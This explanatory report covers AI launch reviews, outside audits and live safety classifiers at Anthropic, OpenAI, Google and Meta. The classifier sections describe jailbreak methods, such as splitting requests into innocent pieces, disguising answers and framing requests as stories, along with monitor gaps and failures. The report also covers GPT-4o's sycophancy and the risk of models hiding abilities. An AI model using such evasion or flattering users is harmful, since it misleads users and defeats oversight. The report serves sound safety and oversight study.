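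Anthropic gave itself more discretion in Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The company also publishes long arguments about the risk from its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on the review a model gets before staff use it internally and on Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

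Human judgement becomes more important when the tests get too easy. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic had to say whether its models could do AI research on their own. The models had saturated most of the automated tests, scoring so high that the tests no longer showed their limits. The finding therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. These staff may know the models better than anyone, but they work for the company that wants to release them. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated too, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

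### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

More ordinary behaviour, such as how a chatbot talks to someone who is upset, is reviewed through a routine process. OpenAI has described in detail how that process failed with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

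The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

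OpenAI had four main kinds of check before a launch:

- Automated tests measured abilities such as maths and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress and did not usually block anything.
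- Experts on OpenAI's staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
- A small share of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. They seemed to like it.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

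The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. This is close to using the same model as the grader in training and the judge in evaluation. If people enjoy being flattered, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both the training and the test.

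OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few experts' unease, and it launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

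OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Spot checks by experts count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
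- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected little to change.

The case doesn't show that a tester's unease should always stop a launch. OpenAI does not say how often its experts felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how often their warnings are right. But a warning can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong. If a bad launch would do ten times as much harm as a week's delay, and the extra week would reveal the fault, delaying makes sense whenever the chance of a fault is above one in ten.

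OpenAI has since developed a way to predict a model's behaviour by simulating its deployment before release. The method, published in June 2026, had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026). If it predicted that 12 messages in 100,000 would show some fault, the true figure would have about an even chance of falling between 8 and 18. It can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about one message in 200,000. Such a simulation could have revealed the sycophancy in advance, but only if somebody had thought to measure it.

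### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta makes similar decisions about new features on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. For years, its staff had to approve each update before it reached users, checking whether it might violate privacy, harm minors or spread harmful content. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission made privacy reviews compulsory.

In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. As Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, describe it, the new process works like this:

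1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI-driven system returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team confirms that it has met the requirements, then launches.
4. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human expertise for novel and complex issues. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas too, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

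Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write the rules in advance and the system applies them. He gave the example of a new product going through a set of rules on deleting data before a final human review. The system sends any issue that it flags, or that the rules don't cover, to a person.

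Both accounts describe a questionnaire and an instant decision, but they differ on how unusual projects are identified. In NPR's account, the product team often decides whether a project is unusual, whereas in Sherman's, the system forwards whatever its rules don't cover. Either way, the review depends on what the team writes in the questionnaire.

Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests nearby strangers as contacts. The team truthfully answers that the feature collects no new data, and the system requires only a standard privacy notice. Nobody has asked whether a violent former partner could use the feature to find someone, so the rules don't flag that risk. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. He also said that Meta judges product teams partly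 on how quickly they launch.

Meta says it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person assesses. These audits could reveal bad rules, but they would have to be large. If the system wrongly approved one project in 200, a random audit of 300 projects would find one or two errors on average, and none about 22% of the time. Auditors would also need to investigate each project afresh, because checking the questionnaire against the rules would only confirm that the software applied them correctly.

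In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the digital rights group EPIC make the more basic objection that AI reproduces patterns from its training, while a major purpose of a risk assessment is to find new dangers. A model trained on Meta's past decisions would also learn Meta's past standards. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want regulators to require assessments that can withstand independent scrutiny, and they want companies to publish them.

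The argument about past standards applies to a system that learns from old decisions, but less clearly to one that follows written rules, like the one Sherman describes. Not all of EPIC's examples favour human reviewers, either. It cites internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved those guidelines. Still, fixed rules are bound to miss risks that their writers didn't foresee, and a reviewer who can ask further questions has a chance of finding them.

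Users in the European Union may be less affected by the change. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep responsibility for decisions and oversight for products there. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to protect their users from harmful content.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, leaving fewer people available for such reviews. It told staff that it needed fewer people because of automated controls. Meta has not published an error rate for the automated decisions, so it is hard to say whether the new process misses more than the old one did.

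### Checks by people outside the company

In all these cases, the people who make the decision work for the company that wants to launch. Developers sometimes ask outsiders to examine a model or the argument for releasing it. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that none of the public models METR had tested had solved. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

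METR has also reviewed the risk reports. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The report's argument includes claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the claim about hidden abilities matters most.

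In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

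The reason a model has a low risk rating affects how long that rating will last. If the model is safe because its safeguards work, the next model may be safe for the same reason. But if it is safe because it can't do much harm, that argument weakens as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes.

The October review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. METR had much more access for a second review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's companion study,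 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Some outside reviews also use evidence that is available only after release. METR (2026) agreed in May that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. METR relied partly on evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model's potential for sabotage, also cites several weeks of public use without major incidents as some reassurance. This is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it would have come too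 late to prevent a bad release.

It is also unclear whether anyone can yet audit these risks the way accountants audit a company's finances. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, since a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. METR said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

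Outsiders have little power to stop a launch. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, may request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models, but the government can't block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

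Later that month, six companies signed an accord with the White House that included independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports. In December, the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to these dates:

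| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Bring minimum company standards for the controls into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

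The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start without standards to check against.

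## Classifiers that screen live conversations

Release tests cover a limited set of prompts, but the public can type anything, and some users will keep rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. Developers therefore run classifiers during conversations to stop answers that the model's training failed to prevent. These classifiers must be fast, because users are waiting for replies, and must use little compute, because they check every message.

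### Checking the question and the answer

The simplest arrangement uses two classifiers. An input classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the model replies, and an output classifier reads the reply. Suppose a user asks for a firm letter to a neighbour about noise. The input classifier lets this harmless request through, but if the letter's third paragraph turns into a threat, the output classifier can stop the reply there.

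Chatbots usually display a reply while they are writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one at Anthropic that gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as a score passes the threshold. It can't take back that decision, so the score that matters is the highest so far:

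effective score at token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t)

One high score is therefore enough to block the rest of a harmless reply, and this is more likely to happen in longer replies.

To see what each classifier contributed, the researchers reran a sample of prompts that testers had written to defeat the system. With safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. These rates are low partly because many testers had altered the questions to get past the classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time.

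### The arithmetic of a cascade

Running a capable classifier on every message is expensive. A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive check only on what the cheap one finds suspicious. If the cheap check costs c₁ per conversation, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check escalates a share e of conversations, then:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The cascade catches a harmful conversation only if both checks flag it:

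recall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the cheap check's recall, and r₂ is the expensive check's recall on the harmful conversations that reach it.

The table shows a cascade applied to a million conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful. The first check uses little compute and flags 98% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones. The second check uses more compute and flags 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

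| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Escalated by the cheap check | 980 | 49,950 |
| Flagged by the expensive check | 931 | 500 |

Overall recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, and precision is 931 / 1,431, or 65%. The single classifier in the earlier chatbot example had a similar recall but a precision of only 16%. If the first check uses 0.1% as much compute as running the chatbot and the second uses 20%, the cascade uses 0.1% + 5.1% × 20%, or about 1.1%.

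Testing the second check on its own doesn't give r₂. Suppose it would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations if it saw them all, but the first check misses 20, so it receives only 980. If it would have missed those 20 anyway, it still catches 950, and the cascade catches as many as the second check would alone. If it would have caught all 20, it catches only 930. The second check will probably also flag a larger share of harmless conversations than it would in ordinary traffic, because the harmless ones that reach it are those that most resemble harmful ones.

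### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted categories, separate from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

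A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. Another model generates new attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on all of this and on ordinary harmless conversations. To cover a new danger, staff can write a new category and generate examples without waiting for real attacks. Spelling out what is permitted also limits refusals of harmless requests.

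Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their results are easy to mix up.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 active human testers | Automated attacks, including methods absent from training |
| Result | Nobody got full answers to all ten target questions | Blocked 95% of attacks, against 14% without classifiers |
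| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra compute | Not given | 23.7% |

The human testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model, and none of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions. But the prototype refused 44% of its traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The later version was practical, but the evidence for its strength comes from automated attacks. The 0.38-point increase is also rough, since it amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations.

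One report on the prototype appeared to contain answers to every question, because a software fault released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions a universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty programme, presumably in a different round of testing.

### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging questions and answers separately. Some attacks spread a harmful request across pieces that each look innocent. Others get the model to disguise its answer so that it seems harmless to a classifier that can't see the question. Some of these attacks also made the model less capable, reducing its score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. But the loss varied a lot between attacks, so Anthropic doesn't count on it as a defence.

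The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier* that reads each answer with the conversation that led to it. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but took 50% more compute than the two classifiers. Anthropic first reduced the compute with a cascade of a small and a large classifier, then replaced the small one with a probe.

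A *probe* reads the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_nh_n + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and a higher z means a higher estimated chance that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored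 model.

The probe's score can jump on a single odd word, so the system uses a running average:

s_t = αz_t + (1 − α)s_(t−1)

With α at 0.5, for example, a single score of 6 among zeros raises the average only to 3, whereas several high scores in a row would push it close to 6. When the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

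final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so a confident classifier can overrule a weak flag from the probe. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. However, if the probe misses an attack completely, the attack never reaches the classifier.

Anthropic compared four designs. In this table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

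| Design | Compute, relative to the oldest design | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is close to the 0.8% obtained by taking 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% overhead. The same system would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute.

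The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic in 2025 to 0.05%. But the drop is about 32% when measured against its newer implementation of the old design, which refused 0.073%. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The result is impressive, especially since testers could earn up to $35,000 and had sample questions with marking guides. But with only one discovery, the true rate could be as high as 2.8 per 100,000 attempts at 95% confidence, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest design. The new system is probably harder to break, but the table doesn't prove it.

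Anthropic has also given government experts at the American and British AI institutes access to its systems at various stages of development to look for weaknesses, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

### Trying a classifier without letting it act

The 0.05% figure comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a classifier scores real conversations but its verdicts don't affect users. Anthropic ran the new system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. At these rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage would clear about 99% of what it received.

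A shadow deployment shows how a classifier behaves on the mix of recipes, homework and code that people actually send, which an artificial test set can only imitate. Staff can read a sample of the flagged conversations to estimate precision, then adjust the threshold before the classifier wrongly refuses anyone. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, including any real attacks, so the share of harmless exchanges it would have refused can hardly be higher.

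A shadow deployment doesn't make recall easier to measure, and it can't show how people respond to being blocked. An ordinary user may give up or rephrase the question, while an attacker learns from every refusal and tries again. The older safeguards also have to stay on in the meantime, since the new classifier isn't blocking anything yet.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner in live use

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage detects the subject of the content, whereas Anthropic's detects signs of harm. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall flag content related to the subject. Safety Reasoner, the model that reads a written policy and reasons about it, then sorts the chatbot's output into detailed categories that determine how the system responds. A student's question about cell division might therefore go to the slower Safety Reasoner because it is about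 biology.

Because the policy is easy to edit, OpenAI often launches a new model with a stricter version and a lot of compute for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policy as it learns the risks in practice. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute.

That is far more than Anthropic's 1%, but the two systems do different jobs. Anthropic's figure is for classifiers that target a few kinds of weapon, while Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos step by step as OpenAI's models generate them. OpenAI gives no error rates for this live use, so we can't tell how much the extra computation improves accuracy.

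Reasoning takes time, so OpenAI sometimes lets the conversation continue while Safety Reasoner is working. The company can intervene later if it finds a problem, but by then the user may have read the answer. This compromise is reasonable when harm builds up over many messages, but poor when a single answer could be dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, lists monitoring separately from blocking safeguards.

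### Probes for cyberattacks

Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection have both built probes to detect help with hacking. Such help is hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both kinds resemble ordinary programming questions.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The main difficulty was long inputs. A user can paste in several whole programs, and a harmful request may be a few dozen words among 900,000 tokens. If a probe's scores are averaged over the whole input, the request barely changes the result. Using only the highest scores can catch the request, but among so many tokens, something harmless usually scores highly too. The chosen probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

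| How the probe combines its scores | Attacks in long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (one version) | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average (the chosen probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |

In Google's experimental cascade, the probe flags or clears the obvious cases and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Recall is therefore the share of attacks that the probe flags outright, plus the share it passes on multiplied by the language model's recall on those attacks. One such cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although the margins of error overlap.

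These probes are much weaker against attackers who adapt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce how often adaptive attacks succeed.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection's probe, which monitors the company's Beam model during long tasks that involve software tools. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so earlier messages affect later scores. The team divided about 52,000 training sessions into more than a million short passages and used a language model to label each one. Because each passage had its own label, the probe could learn to flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if Beam refused it.

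The table compares it with Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

| | Reflection's probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions containing harm detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless test sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
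| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe outperforms Kimi K3 mainly at locating harm within a session. The two are nearly equal at deciding whether a session contains any harm. Most of the probe's false alarms on passages came from sessions that contained harm elsewhere, and many of those passages looked harmful to the researchers, so some of the errors may be in the labels. Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms on ordinary coding, though it judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. A stricter threshold reduced the probe's flags on ordinary coding to 0.09% of sessions, but also lowered its recall on harmful passages to 65%.

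Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan had made on Beam. The probe reduced the share that succeeded without triggering a flag from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. At least one attack also still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

Even a probe that needs little computation takes some hardware to run. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's four graphics processors. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the slowdown to 0.6% but increased the number of processors by 25%.

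### Researchers whose work looks dangerous

Wrongful refusals can fall mostly on a few professions. If a system refuses 500 of a million harmless conversations, the overall rate is 0.05%. But if 400 of those refusals occur among 4,000 conversations with chemists, the rate for chemists is 10%.

Published results suggest this effect but don't show how large it is in live traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that their later version's false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Anthropic's newer probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Google had security experts collect harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. The probe Google chose flagged 6.7% of these questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14%, while each flagged less than 1% of ordinary programming requests.

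Google accepted this imbalance deliberately. In choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on these security questions. This weighting makes sense for a product with a huge general audience, but it subjects security researchers to more false alarms in order to keep other people safe.

Better classifiers would help only up to a point, because a legitimate vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same words. In September 2026, Anthropic reported disrupting several cases in which scientists used Claude for biology research that could help someone develop weapons, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). The company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Checking the scientists' identities and employers could settle some of these cases,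 but a classifier that reads only the conversation can't do that.

### Conversations outside the classifiers' reach

A classifier's measured recall applies only to the harms it covers. Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons does not cover threatening letters to a neighbour, and Reflection's probe applies a fixed policy on cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues say that extending the probe to biological weapons would take new training data, a clear policy and separate tests. A probe is also tied to the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers who replace the model would need to at least recheck the probe and probably retrain it.

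Classifiers can also fail to run on some of the conversations they are meant to screen. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). If a classifier catches 95% of violations but runs on only 90% of the conversations where they occur, it catches 85.5% overall. To find such gaps, developers have to compare the number of conversations the model handled with the number the classifier scored, because more thorough testing of the classifier wouldn't reveal them.

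## Automated moderation on social media platforms

A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, but a social media post can reach millions, and other people can copy it. Platforms therefore look for copies of banned material as well as new violations, and they can recheck a post long after it appeared.

### The path of one post

Suppose a Facebook user posts a photograph of a police officer with the caption "We know where you sleep". A large platform might process it like this:

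1. Software compares the photograph's hash, or digital fingerprint, with those of pictures that reviewers have already judged. If it matches a banned picture, the platform can delete the post at once.
2. If nothing matches, classifiers score the picture and caption for threats, nudity, hate speech and other violations.
3. Fixed rules turn the scores into an action, such as removing the post, showing it to fewer people or sending it for review.
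4. A language model or a person reviews the uncertain cases under the written policy.
5. The platform notifies the user of what it has done, and the user can appeal.

Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, a study for the British regulator Ofcom, found that most of the platforms they interviewed tag each item with whatever their systems detect and leave the action to fixed rules. The rules for threats might look like this, with invented figures:

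| Score for "threat" | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | Remove the post |
| 0.80 to 0.98 | Show it to fewer people and queue it for review |
| Below 0.80 | Leave it up unless users report it |

A post with a score of 0.85 would reach fewer people while it waited. This limits the harm without deleting the post, but users may not notice that their reach has fallen, and if they don't, they can't appeal.

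Reviewers don't read every post that users report. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Meta decides which posts to leave out of human review partly by how serious the threat is and how many people are likely to see it. The company would not say how many reports no person reads. One simple way to order a queue would be:

priority = probability of a violation × severity × expected views

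If the post about the officer has a 60% chance of violating the policy, a severity of 10 and 50 expected views, its priority is 300. A nude photograph with a 95% chance, a severity of 1 and 10,000 expected views has a priority of 9,500, so reviewers would see it first. Counting views makes sense for nudity, but a threat can do all its harm by reaching one person.

### How matching repeats a mistake

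Matching saves reviewers from judging the same picture thousands of times. But it finds only material that someone has already identified, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) noted in a comment on Meta's system. It also repeats any mistake that reviewers made about the original.

*Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes a mistaken automated removal. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, based on the national police crest, of three officers beating someone on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but reviewers had mistakenly added it to a "bank", a collection of hashes, for content about criminal organisations. In January 2022, Meta's automated system matched the post to the bank and removed it, although it had three views and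 no user reports. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence.

Meta had also removed other users' copies of the cartoon, and users appealed 215 of these removals. Reviewers granted 210 of the appeals, or 98%, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta eventually reversed every removal, so the five rejections, presumably including this user's, were mistakes too. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

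Two safeguards had failed. The first was a rule that two reviewers had to agree before a picture was added to this type of bank. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pictures, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag only 0.25%. But two people can easily make the same mistake when a picture contains a misleading detail, such as a police emblem beside a violent scene. The second safeguard was Meta's automatic alert for content with many successful appeals. It went off around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had reviewed the cartoon.

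Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, which includes the company's response, describes a stronger safeguard called an "appeals circuit breaker". After a small number of successful appeals, it automatically pauses enforcement against the picture until someone reviews it again. The breaker triggers sooner when more people appeal. If 2% of affected users appeal and the breaker needs five successful appeals, the system will wrongly remove about 250 posts before enforcement pauses. Reviewers can then move the picture to an "ignore" bank, which repeats the correct decision and so prevents further removals.

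The Board also asked Meta to publish how often banks for each policy contain harmless content. Meta declined, arguing that figures for one component could mislead because later steps may correct its errors. That is a fair point about the system's overall accuracy, but in the Colombian case the later steps restored 210 posts without fixing the source of the errors.

### Meta's shift to language models

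Meta has long used people to review much of what its classifiers and users flag, including thousands of contractors, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. When Meta announced its more advanced AI in March 2026, it also said that it would rely less on outside contractors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against account closures. The announcement included these early results:

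| Target | Reported result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to steal login details | 5,000 a day stopped that no review team had caught | How many it missed, and how many harmless messages it stopped |
| Celebrity impersonation | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Whether impersonation fell as much as reporting |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much found as by review teams, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | The original mistake rate |
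| Ads with scams and other serious violations | 7% fewer views | How many views remained |

In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. For some types of content, Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first 50% to 2025, before the announcement. The shift also covers advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). Matching and classifiers already settle many cases without review, so half of review requests is not half of all decisions.

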